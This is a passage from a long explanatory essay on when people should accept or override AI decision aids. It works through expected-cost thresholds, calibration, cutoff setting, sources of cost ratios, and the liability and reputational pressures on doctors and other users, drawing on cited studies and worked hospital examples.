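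Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work. Those in the fixed-bonus group chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% in the baseline group. Some may have reached the same answer themselves, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. An employer who pays for evidence of checking may therefore end up paying people who haven't checked.

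### Overreliance or sound economy?

Holstein and colleagues define overreliance as following an AI when one's own judgement would be more accurate. By that definition, a ward doctor who accepts the aid's negatives is overrelying on it, since the specialist's review is never wrong. But reviewing all 820 negatives would cost 246 units and prevent 10 misses worth 200, so the specialist's time is better used elsewhere. Holstein and colleagues allow that workers may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort when the stakes are low, though they insist on accuracy in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. The expected-cost rule has no separate category for such fields, but it assigns their errors a higher cost, so the cost of a check matters less.

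The disagreement is partly about what to count. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) separates the quality of the final decision from the cost of gathering information for it. On the general ward, one can get worse while the other improves. Without the aid, the doctor should send everyone for the perfect review, at a cost of 300 with no errors. With the aid, the doctor should review only the positives, at a total cost of 254 with 10 misses. An auditor who counts only errors would say that the aid has made care worse, but counting the reviews as well would show that it has lowered the total cost, because the specialist does 820 fewer of them.

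Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers average decision quality when only two states are possible, such as infected and uninfected. This result does not apply to the hospital example because the specialist charges the same for every patient. In their model, a person can gather any amount of information, and its cost depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so confirming something nearly certain costs little. A blood test with a fixed price is closer to the hospital example, while a doctor who glances at easy charts and studies hard ones is closer to their model. They also show that with three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even in their model, because it can make a person confident enough to stop checking when further checking would have been valuable.

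Skipped checks are still a concern, partly because the person who saves the effort is often not the person who suffers from the error. Suppose a tired doctor treats the review as costing 0.6 of a false alarm when its full cost to everyone is 0.3. The doctor's band then runs from 3% to 40%, so positives on the ward go unchecked and the cost rises from 254 to 290. This is overreliance even by the expected-cost rule, because the doctor skipped a check that was worth its full cost. The effort of checking can justify accepting a recommendation, but only when its cost is calculated for everyone the decision affects.

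Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports studies in which people relied less on a faulty AI when they had more to gain from engaging with the task, as the effort model predicts. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but that this had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgement. Even with no value placed on saving effort, the most accurate policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people.

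The other reason is that checking helps users learn how reliable the aid is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn whether the AI was right only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisier signal that makes the AI look better than it is. The formulas in this section leave out this benefit because they treat the aid's sensitivity as known and count only how a check would help the present patient. But a doctor who never checks negatives could take a long time to notice that the aid had started to miss more infections.

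A doctor who is not certain of the aid's sensitivity should check a few of the ward's negatives, even though the band implies accepting them all. Suppose a change in the hospital's records system cuts the sensitivity from 90% to 50%. The share of negatives that are wrong then rises from 1.2% to 5.8%, and accepting them all costs 1,000 units per 1,000 patients instead of 200. Reviewing 100 negatives chosen at random would reveal about six infections instead of the expected one, which would alert the doctor to the problem. While the aid is working properly, the same review costs 30 units and saves about 24 by catching missed infections, so its net cost is about 6 units.

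## What changes if the aid's own cutoff already reflects the costs?

The hospital aid's sensitivity can change because of a faulty records system or because somebody moves the aid's cutoff. An aid that gives a yes-or-no label usually computes a score first, and the cutoff is a setting that determines the score at which the label switches from negative to positive. Lowering the cutoff catches more infections but also flags more uninfected patients. A user who sees only labels may not know how far the cutoff is from the action threshold, t, which depends on the user's costs.

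Suppose an aid gives each of 1,000 patients a score equal to that patient's true chance of infection. It scores 850 patients at 1% and 150 at 20%, so about 38.5 of the 1,000 are infected. The doctor's cost ratio (R) is 20, so t is 4.8%.

If the cutoff is 50%, the aid labels every patient negative. On average, 3.9% of them are infected, which is below t, so a doctor who sees only the labels should accept them all. That leaves 38.5 infected patients untreated, at a cost of 770. A doctor who sees the scores would treat the 150 patients who score 20%. The drug is unnecessary for 120 of them, and 8.5 infected patients in the other group go untreated, so the cost is 120 + 170 = 290.

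Moving the cutoff to 4.8% produces the same treatment decisions without showing anyone a score. The 150 patients at 20% now get a positive label, and a doctor who follows the labels also has a cost of 290. Accuracy falls from 96% to 87%.

If the scores are correct and the cutoff equals t, every patient with a negative result has a risk below t, and every patient with a positive result has a risk above it. A doctor with no other evidence should follow the aid in both cases. The stakes alone justify overriding the aid only if its cutoff doesn't suit the doctor's costs or patients.

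The hospital can lower the cost of errors by keeping the same model and using different cutoffs in the referral unit and on the general ward. Suppose, as before, that the aid's score follows two bell curves, with the cutoff halfway between their averages. In the referral unit at R = 20, the doctor should override every negative, at a cost of 500 per 1,000 patients. The best cutoff for this unit gives a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 54.5%. The doctor should then follow both positive and negative recommendations, and the cost falls to about 299. On the general ward, the best cutoff gives a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 83.4%, and lowers the cost from 290 to about 261.

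### Counting the stakes twice

The aid's cutoff is set as low as 4.8% because missing an infection is 20 times as bad as giving an unneeded drug. A doctor who gets a negative might treat the patient anyway for the same reason, but if the doctor does this with every negative, everyone gets the drug.

| What the doctor sees and does | Patients treated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels cut at 50%, follows them | 0 | 770 |
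| Scores, compares them with t | 150 | 290 |
| Labels cut at 4.8%, follows them | 150 | 290 |
| Labels cut at 4.8%, overrides every negative | 1,000 | 962 |

This mistake is double counting of the stakes. It can also happen with scores, because developers sometimes build the costs into a model's training by penalising it more for one kind of error. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, work out what such a model should report. If a missed infection counts w times as much as a false alarm and the true probability is p, the best output is:

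weighted score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of infection by w. With w = 20, a patient at 1% gets a score of 16.8%, and a patient at 20% gets 83.3%. The right cutoff for these scores is 50%, because they already include the costs. A doctor who mistakes 16.8% for a probability and compares it with 4.8% will treat everyone. This applies the factor of 20 twice, so the doctor acts as if a miss were 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

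Developers can build a cost ratio into an aid without intending to. When a disease is rare, they often balance the training data so that the sick and the healthy carry equal weight as groups. Autor and colleagues show that this changes the scores in the same way as a cost ratio does. Among the 1,000 patients, the uninfected outnumber the infected by 25 to 1, so balancing would multiply the aid's odds of infection by 25.

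A doctor can take costs into account without counting them twice. If 1% of the aid's negatives are wrong, the doctor can calculate that leaving a patient with a negative result untreated has an expected cost of 0.2, compared with 0.99 for treatment, and accept the negative. This calculation uses the cost ratio only once, because the 1% is a probability wherever the cutoff is set.

A user who sees only labels therefore needs to know how often positive and negative labels are correct at the current cutoff, among patients like their own. A user who sees scores needs to know whether they are probabilities and, if not, what weight the developer applied. The user can then recover the probability by converting the score to odds, dividing by that weight, and converting back. The 16.8% score is odds of 20 to 99, and dividing by the weight of 20 gives odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%.

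If the aid's score gives true probabilities, a cutoff of c implies a cost ratio of (1 − c)/c, so a 50% cutoff implies a ratio of 1 and a 4.8% cutoff implies a ratio of about 20. A doctor who has no other evidence, and whose own ratio is no higher than the aid's, can accept any negative result.

### Training a model with the costs built in

Building the costs into training seems sensible because training can then focus on reducing the errors that matter most. Autor and colleagues tested this using 91,324 chest X-rays, each showing one of several diseases or no finding. They trained a neural network to tell these diagnoses apart, and in the main comparison they weighted pneumonia 99 times as heavily as any other diagnosis.

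The researchers trained the network five times with the 99-to-1 weighting and five times without it. They then adjusted the unweighted networks' probabilities using the formula for weighted scores. They judged both versions by the same weighted loss, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the true diagnosis and counts pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases.

Measured by those same costs, the version with the costs built in had an average loss of 0.805, compared with 0.749 for the version adjusted afterwards. Even its best run had a higher loss than the adjusted version's worst. Both versions did better than a model trained without weights and left unadjusted, so the costs do need to be accounted for at some stage.

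Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training rewards: learning to tell images apart, and choosing what to report given what the model has learned. The weighting leads the model to report the right score given what it has learned, but it can make the model learn less. With a weight of 99, an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a weighted score of 92%, and an image with a 50% chance should get 99%. Because these scores are so close, the model gains little in training from learning to tell the two images apart.

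This explanation is incomplete. At a cost ratio of 99 the action threshold is 1%, so the difference between 10% and 50% doesn't affect treatment either. Autor and colleagues also find that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia. The experimental evidence that the adjusted models did better is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

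Decisions improved less than probabilities did. A weighted measure of correct diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.355 to 0.363 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It did not change for an enlarged heart or for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. The pneumonia figure depends on few patients, since a test set of about 18,000 images would include only about 55 with the disease. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern, with small gains in decisions, in two sets of everyday photographs. All of these tasks had more than two possible answers. Three of the same researchers had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found an effect in the same direction, but too small to matter much in practice.

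For a yes-or-no aid, the stronger reason to keep costs out of training is practical. If a model reports probabilities, two departments with different cost ratios can each set their own cutoff without retraining it.

### Letting users set the cutoff

Another option is to let each user choose the cutoff. Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people can do this well. Engineering students managed a simulated production line on which a cue showed red for a possibly faulty product and green for an intact one. The cue was their only evidence about each product. The students knew what share of products was faulty and how many points they would lose for each error. They set the cue's cutoff and could change it after every ten products.

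One group got no further information. A second group saw the sensitivity and specificity that each cutoff they tried would produce, and a third saw the predictive values for each cutoff they tried.

The first experiment, with 69 students in the analysis, used batches in which either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. Students lost 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other. With 15% faulty, the best cutoff, expressed as the likelihood ratio at which the cue turns red, was 2.4 when misses lost more points and 13.6 when false alarms did. Switching which error lost more points should therefore have moved the cutoff by a factor of 5.8, but on average the students moved it by a factor of only about 1.6.

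The students responded better to the share of faulty products, at least when they saw predictive values. The best cutoff differed by a factor of 32 between the two shares. Students who saw predictive values moved their cutoff by a factor of about 38, and those who saw sensitivity and specificity moved theirs by a factor of about 3. Students with predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those with sensitivity and specificity and 11.8 for those with neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant.

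The second experiment, with 54 students in the analysis, compared the two influences directly. In the basic batch, 30% of products were faulty and false alarms were costlier. In another batch, 85% were faulty. In a third, the share stayed at 30% but misses were costlier. Botzer and colleagues chose the figures so that both changes called for the same new cutoff.

| Batch | Best cutoff | Group shown predictive values | Group shown sensitivity and specificity |
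|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faulty, false alarms costlier | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 85% faulty, false alarms costlier | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% faulty, misses costlier | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.66 |

The group with predictive values moved too far when faults became common and not far enough when misses became costlier. In the third batch, these students still wanted evidence for a fault before the cue turned red, although they should have accepted evidence somewhat against one. Students who saw sensitivity and specificity moved about equally for both changes, but too little. Overall, predictive values again led to the smallest losses, at 7.5 points per product, compared with 9.5 for sensitivity and specificity and 12.8 for neither, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

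Afterwards, many students said they had looked for a cutoff that made them about 95% sure of one result and about 85% sure of the other. This strategy works tolerably when the best cutoff depends mostly on how common faults are, but it leaves out the costs of errors. Among the 1,000 patients, the best cutoff gives a PPV of 20%, and no cutoff gives a higher one, so a doctor who insisted on 85% would never treat anyone. Botzer and colleagues expect a similar problem when faults are very rare, because users who want a high PPV would set the cutoff so high that the cue would detect almost no faults.

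A user needs predictive values to apply the cost rule, but these results suggest that seeing them can distract users from the costs. All the students had taken statistics courses, where 95% has a special status, so other people might aim for different figures. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating the cutoff from the probabilities and costs and setting it automatically where possible.

### Advising only when a disagreement is worthwhile

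An aid can also take account of the user's own judgement. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, design an advisor for experts who make their own decision first. It offers a recommendation only if it disagrees with the expert and expects the disagreement to be worth the trouble. Their loss formula implies that it should advise when:

chance that the expert accepts × expected saving from the change > cost of the disagreement

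Suppose disagreeing with the hospital doctor costs half as much as a false alarm, and the doctor accepts half of all contrary advice. If the doctor plans not to treat a patient with a 20% risk, treatment would lower the expected cost by 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 false alarms. Objecting would save half of that on average, or 1.6, which is more than 0.5, so the advisor should object. If the doctor plans to treat a patient with a 1% risk, withholding the drug would save 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. Objecting would save about 0.4 on average, which is less than 0.5, so the advisor should stay silent.

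Wolczynski and colleagues tested the design on heart disease records with a simulated expert. In one case, a miss was three times as costly as a false alarm, which puts the action threshold at 25%. The expert correctly diagnosed only 60% of younger patients with the disease but 95% of everyone else. The simulation assigned no cost to disagreements. It also made the expert more willing to accept advice that a patient had the disease and less willing to accept advice that a patient did not.

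The advisor disagreed with the expert about 28% of patients, and it almost always recommended changing a negative diagnosis to a positive one. It prevented 70% of the expert's misses. The expert also accepted many false alarms, so the total number of errors rose by about 18%, but the total cost of errors fell. An ordinary model that advised on every patient prevented 26% of the misses, raised the number of errors by 41% and left the cost almost unchanged.

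Only 35% of the selective advisor's objections were correct, but that is above the 25% threshold, so the advice could still be good even though most objections were wrong. A doctor using such an advisor would have to read "disease" as "worth treating", since most of the patients in question would be healthy.

An advantage of this design is that it counts costs in the final decision, allowing for how the expert reacts to advice. If the expert already leans towards caution, the advisor can learn this from past responses and adjust. But no people took part, and the assumption that the expert accepts positive advice more readily favours the one-sided strategy. The advisor was also not selective enough with older patients. Its advice contradicted the expert's judgement for about 60% of those without the disease, and final decisions about older patients were slightly worse than those the expert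 made alone.

### Showing less than the full score

For a doctor who uses probabilities correctly, a score is at least as good as a label, but people who misuse probabilities may do better with less information. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing the score with a few categories divided at carefully chosen points.

Suppose a loan officer should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but gives the aid's score too little weight and approves only those with scores above 60%. If the officer sees the exact scores, they wrongly reject everyone who scores between 50% and 60%. If the aid reports only that a score is above 50%, the officer can't tell these applicants from the stronger ones and may approve them all.

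Dreyfuss and Hoong show that when the designer doesn't know what else the user has noticed, the best single cutoff is roughly the score at which someone with no other information should start to act. If the AI's score is a probability, that cutoff is t.

They tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct decision, so both errors cost the same and t was 50%. Some had no AI, some saw its full score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a single cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants with the 50% label were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the full score. The 50% label also did better than the other two labels, so the benefit came from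 the choice of cutoff and not just from simplicity.

In this experiment, the participants' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's prediction, so, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, letting the AI decide alone would have been even better. In their own fact-checking experiment, people did add information, and when people had to make every decision, showing them the full score was best. A simpler three-level signal, like a traffic light, did about as well. The two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of participants, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from what people knew.

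Both experiments had equal costs. At R = 20, if the label's cutoff were t, doctors who followed it would treat a group in which four out of five patients are uninfected. The students in Botzer and colleagues' study found it hard to accept predictive values that low, and doctors might too.

### Why scores must be calibrated

Comparing a score with t makes sense only if the score is calibrated, which means that about 5% of patients with a score of 5% have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly without being calibrated. Suppose the aid overstated the odds of infection sixfold for all 1,000 patients. The 850 patients at 1% would get a score of 5.7% and the 150 at 20% would get 60%, so a doctor using t = 4.8% would treat everyone, at a cost of 962. If the aid understated the odds sixfold, the higher-risk group would get 4%, and the doctor would treat nobody, at a cost of 770. Both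 errors keep the patients in the right order but lead to wrong decisions, because only the higher-risk group's true risk is above t.

Calibration isn't enough on its own, either. An aid that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 3.9% would be calibrated, but the doctor couldn't use its scores to decide which patients to treat.

Calibration can also fail when an aid is used on new patients. If the disease looks the same in both places and only the base rate differs, Autor and colleagues correct the score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. For example, if 10% of patients are infected in the original ward and 50% in the new unit, the odds are multiplied by 9, so a score of 20% becomes 69%.

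A simple correction may not be enough. In a Boston-area study of the Epic Sepsis Model, Tuttle and colleagues found that alerts were correct less often for the oldest patients than for the youngest, even though sepsis was far more common among the oldest. This is only indirect evidence about calibration, because the flagged patients in the two groups may have had different scores.

An aid's stated confidence can be badly wrong in the cases where a user most needs it. In Wolczynski and colleagues' heart disease example, the advisor's stated confidence averaged 87% when it disagreed with the expert, but only 35% of those objections were correct. This confidence was calculated from how often each of the advisor's rules was right across all the patients the rule covered. A rule is much less likely to be right when a fairly accurate expert has reached the opposite conclusion. A doctor who already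 has a firm opinion about a patient should therefore not treat the aid's score as the final probability, even if the score is calibrated across all patients.

When misses are very costly, calibration matters most at low scores, where small errors can change the decision. A score of 6% for a patient whose true risk is 3% leads to the wrong choice at R = 20 but makes no difference at R = 1. Checking calibration at low scores takes many patients. Among 1,000 patients with scores near 5%, a hospital would expect about 50 infections, but chance could move the observed rate by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the hospital could not be sure whether their true risk was above or below the 4.8% threshold. Near the threshold, however, the two actions have almost the same expected cost, so an error of that size would cost at most about a third of a false alarm per patient.

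## Where do the cost figures come from, and whose costs count?

A doctor with a well-calibrated score still needs a threshold to compare it with, and the threshold depends on the cost ratio, R. So far the hospital's ratio of 20 has been an assumption. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how to build a ratio from medical outcomes. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure the cost of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill.

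| | Cancer | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 (miss) | 0 |

The figure of 95 covers late diagnosis and surgery by a general surgeon instead of a specialist cancer unit. The 15 accounts for the women who die or become severely ill even when doctors find the cancer early, and for the harm done by treatment. The 5 accounts for the risk of complications, such as a blood clot or an injured bowel, from surgery on a benign tumour. The 0 is for an ultrasound scan, which is very safe.

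The net cost of a miss is 95 − 15 = 80 and the net cost of a false alarm is 5, so R is 16. The action threshold, t, is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%. Here a death and a severe complication count as equally bad. If missed cancers mostly kill and unneeded operations mostly cause complications that women survive, the true ratio is higher than 16 and the threshold is lower.

### Why a dataset can't supply the threshold

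Researchers often skip this step and let a computer pick the cutoff that gives the fewest errors in their data. Wynants and colleagues call it a myth that a statistician can find the best threshold this way, because minimising errors assumes that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. For ADNEX, that method gives a cutoff of 31%. Another common choice is the share of tumours in the data that were malignant, which was 41%. The table applies the paper's sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 women, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 16.

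| Cutoff | Missed cancers | Unneeded interventions | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 361 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 876 |
| 41% | 70 | 71 | 141 | 1,186 |
| None (intervene for everyone) | 0 | 590 | 590 | 590 |

The cutoff with the fewest errors is worse than intervening for every woman. Since one unit of cost is a 5% chance of death or severe illness, moving the cutoff from 31% to 6% would spare about 26 women in every 1,000. A cutoff chosen from the data could also differ by chance in another sample of women.

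A threshold depends on the decision being made and is not part of the model. The same ADNEX score might help one doctor decide on a scan and another decide on surgery, and surgery needs a higher threshold because an unneeded operation does more harm than an unneeded scan. Thresholds also change when the evidence or the committee changes. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventive treatment of heart disease, and a later US guideline raised it again.

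Wynants and colleagues also reject the idea that risk groups are generally more useful than a continuous risk. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer may count as "low-risk" under a 31% cutoff, but she and her doctor might well act differently if they saw the number. The researchers make an exception for emergencies, where staff have no time to discuss a percentage.

### Asking people for their thresholds

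When a hospital lacks good data on outcomes, it can ask people how many unneeded operations they would accept to find one cancer, as Wynants and colleagues suggest. The largest number a person would accept is R. An R of 16 gives a threshold of 6%, and an R of 99 gives 1%.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried a longer procedure with 95 postgraduate students, most of them doctors working in Africa or Asia. Each group listed the harms of acting unnecessarily and the harms of failing to act when action was needed. The students merged these into non-overlapping statements, rated each statement's importance and discussed the ratings. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of unnecessary action is the threshold, because it equals the cost of a false alarm divided by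 the combined cost of both errors, which is 1/(1 + R).

Some students also read descriptions of individual patients (vignettes) and said whether they would act. The vignette threshold is the probability of disease at which half of the answers favour action.

| Decision | Threshold from weighing harms | Threshold from vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 50% to 53% (four sessions) | 36% |
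| Switch to second-line HIV drugs | 24% and 42% (two sessions) | Not done |
| Isolate a possible Covid-19 case early in the outbreak | 43% | 24% |

Students' individual thresholds varied widely, but they always said they would accept their group's threshold for a real programme. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the students were in a class with the people who designed the method.

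The vignettes gave lower thresholds both times. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that "first do no harm" carries more weight in a group discussion. Or the students may have overestimated the risk. The tuberculosis calculation used probabilities agreed by four experts, so if a student with a threshold of 50% thought a patient had a 50% risk when the experts had agreed on 36%, the student's threshold would appear to be 36%. The same problem could affect the South African tuberculosis thresholds described earlier, which also came from hypothetical patients.

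A harm's cost is its severity multiplied by its probability, but some students argued strongly for avoiding death even when it was unlikely. The number of harms listed may also affect how students weigh them. The HIV group with the 24% threshold listed four harms of switching drugs needlessly and seven of failing to switch, while the other HIV group listed seven and six. Jacobs and colleagues think the first group's threshold would have been higher if it had listed more harms of switching needlessly. In the Covid-19 session, however, students gave more weight to the shorter list.

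### Deciding when R is uncertain

Suppose the hospital's staff agree only that R is between 5 and 50, a range narrow enough for the general ward but not for the referral unit. The treatment threshold is then between 2.0% and 16.7%. For any R in that range, the doctor should leave a patient with a 1.2% risk untreated and treat one with a 50% risk. The staff need to argue about R only for patients whose risk is between 2.0% and 16.7%. For example, a patient with a 10% risk should get the drug only if R exceeds 9.

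Averaging can settle such a case, but the answer depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose R is equally likely to be 5 or 50. If the doctor is unsure only how bad a missed infection is, the doctor averages R, which gives 27.5 and a threshold of 3.5%. If the doctor is unsure only how bad the side effects are, the doctor averages 1/R instead. The average of 0.2 and 0.02 is 0.11, which gives a threshold of 9.9%. A patient with a 5% risk would get the drug in the first case but not in the second.

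People who disagree about R can still compare policies by net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus 1/R times the share wrongly treated. Because 1/R equals t/(1 − t), net benefit depends on the threshold t. A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might choose. The figures below, per 1,000 women, follow from the published accuracy of ADNEX, with the cutoff set equal to the threshold in each case.

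| Threshold | Use ADNEX | Intervene for everyone | Intervene for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 387 | 372 | 0 |
| 10% | 378 | 344 | 0 |
| 20% | 352 | 263 | 0 |
| 50% | 253 | −180 | 0 |

At a threshold of 6%, using ADNEX instead of intervening for everyone is as good as finding 15 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary operations. ADNEX has the highest net benefit in every row, so surgeons with thresholds of 6% and 50% should both use it, but with different cutoffs.

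For an aid with a fixed cutoff, the curves can cross within the disputed range. In the referral unit, following the hospital aid has a higher net benefit than treating everyone if the threshold is above 10%, but not if it is lower. The 10% threshold corresponds to the break-even ratio of 9.

### When one more false alarm costs more than the last

All these calculations give every false alarm the same cost. Wynants and colleagues point out that when waiting lists for specialists are long, a false alarm also delays treatment for someone who needs it.

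Suppose treatment requires a special bed, all but one of the beds are full, and the next patient in line has a 50% chance of infection. At R = 20, leaving that patient untreated has an expected cost of 10, and treating the patient would have cost 0.5, so losing the bed costs 9.5. Anyone else who takes the bed imposes this cost, whether infected or not. If k is the cost to other patients of using the bed, it belongs in both of the "treat" cells of the cost table. The net cost of a miss falls to R − k, the net cost of a false alarm rises to 1 + k, and the threshold becomes:

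t = (1 + k) / (1 + R)

With k = 9.5, this is 10.5/21, or 50%. A 10% risk that justifies treatment when beds are free does not justify it when they are short. In that case, if the stakes are the same for both patients, the doctor should give the last bed to the one more likely to be infected.

Repeated false alarms can also wear down attention. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) describes false positives from AI as a further source of stress for radiologists. Stress doesn't measure how many true alarms staff overlook, so the rate used here is only an illustration. If every ten false alarms led staff to ignore one true alarm, each false alarm would cost 1 for the unneeded drug plus 20/10 for its share of the miss, or 3 in total. R would fall from 20 to 6.7, and the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 13%.

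If this effect grows as alarms accumulate, the harm from the next false alarm depends on how many came before it. The hospital then has to choose a threshold for the ward by comparing the total harm at different alarm rates, because it can't set the threshold one patient at a time.

### When the clinic loses and patients gain

The person who decides whether to use an aid often bears different costs from the patient. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, examine a clinic whose radiologists use AI to look for cancer. They give a correct positive a utility of 2, a correct negative 1, a false alarm −1 and a miss −10. In their illustrative figures, AI raises sensitivity from 72.5% to 80% and specificity from 77.5% to 80%, which raises the average utility of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient.

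They then add rewards and penalties for results that would have been different without the AI. These apply only if somebody discovers that the AI changed the result. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, which may conclude that the radiologist would have found it without the AI, but nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to see whether the AI deserves the credit.

| Result caused by using AI | Cases per 1,000 | Chance of discovery | Utility if discovered | Effect per patient |
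|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 25 | 1% | +5 | +0.001 |
| Cancer missed | 10 | 80% | −30 | −0.240 |
| False alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| False alarm avoided | 90 | 1% | +5 | +0.005 |

The effects add up to −0.248, which brings the clinic's expected utility down to 0.15. Without AI it was 0.18, so the clinic does better by refusing the aid, even though the aid finds 25 extra cancers for every 10 it causes radiologists to miss.

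The result is sensitive to the numbers, which Lehner and Yeo made up to illustrate the method. If the penalty for a miss that the AI caused were 26 instead of 30, the clinic would be slightly better off using the AI. It would also be better off using the AI if reviewers noticed the extra cancers found with it as often as the extra cancers missed. The outcome utilities are also questionable, because Lehner and Yeo treat the rise from 0.18 to 0.40 as a benefit to patients but describe the figures from the clinic's point of view. The −10 for a miss, for example, already includes the risk of a malpractice suit.

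The penalties also change when a radiologist should accept the AI's recommendation. Counting only the outcomes, the net cost of a miss is 12 and the net cost of a false alarm is 2, so R is 6 and the threshold is 14.3%. If the AI calls a scan negative that the radiologist would have called positive, accepting the negative adds an expected penalty of 0.8 × 30 = 24 if the patient has cancer, which lowers the threshold to about 5.4%. If the AI calls a scan positive that the radiologist would have called negative, the threshold is about 15.4%, close to the threshold without penalties. A radiologist protecting the clinic would therefore override a negative for a patient with a 10% risk, although accepting it has the lower expected cost when only the outcomes count.

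Lehner and Yeo's remedy is to set separate confidence thresholds for accepting the AI's positive and negative readings. In their simulation, radiologists first accept any reading the AI is confident in, positive or negative, and read the other scans alone. When the AI and the radiologists often disagree, this raises outcome utility by 0.078 over having no AI, but the clinic loses because it gets blamed for misses. Lehner and Yeo then set the threshold for negatives so high that radiologists never accept one automatically. The gain in outcome utility falls to 0.066, but the blame almost disappears, and patients and the clinic both benefit.

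About 15% of the gain to patients is therefore lost in getting the clinic to use the AI at all. Showing radiologists the AI's explanations for the remaining scans improves outcomes further, but it brings back the blame, because an explanation sometimes persuades a radiologist to accept a wrong answer. The simulation has 42 adjustable settings, so it shows that these conflicts are possible but not how common they are.

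### Being seen to rely on AI

A user may also worry about looking incompetent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to each sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After choosing an answer, a worker saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker was as accurate without its help. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay.

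For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and Almog told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI.

Workers whose AI use was visible switched answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not become better at choosing when to switch.

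In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right. If the evaluator penalises switching, the worker should switch only when the AI's confidence exceeds the worker's own by some margin. Almog estimated the penalty by asking rehired workers to score other workers' profiles. The points they deducted for each percentage point of AI use were about a third of the points they added for each percentage point of accuracy. With a penalty that large and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the margin is 36 points, so a worker would switch only when less than 49% sure of their first answer.

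The workers scoring these profiles earned more if they picked accurate partners and gained nothing by punishing AI use itself. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference. When Almog asked workers what they wanted their public feedback to emphasise, 26% of those whose AI use would be disclosed chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% of the others.

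These workers bore part of the cost of their lost accuracy, but when a doctor overrides an aid to look independent, most of that cost falls on the patient. Concern about image is a private cost, like the effort of checking a recommendation or the doctor's anticipated regret.

### What jurors and patients think of overrides

Fear of a lawsuit can push a doctor the other way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a trade report on the same experiment, people judged the radiologist less severely when they also saw the AI's error rates.

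This reaction may be fair, because a radiologist who dismisses an AI's positive result has more reason to suspect disease than one who never saw a positive result. How much more depends on how often the AI's positives are wrong, which jurors can't know without the error rates.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up by the same group. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. A second reading is a check whose legal value to the radiologist can differ from its medical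 value to the patient.

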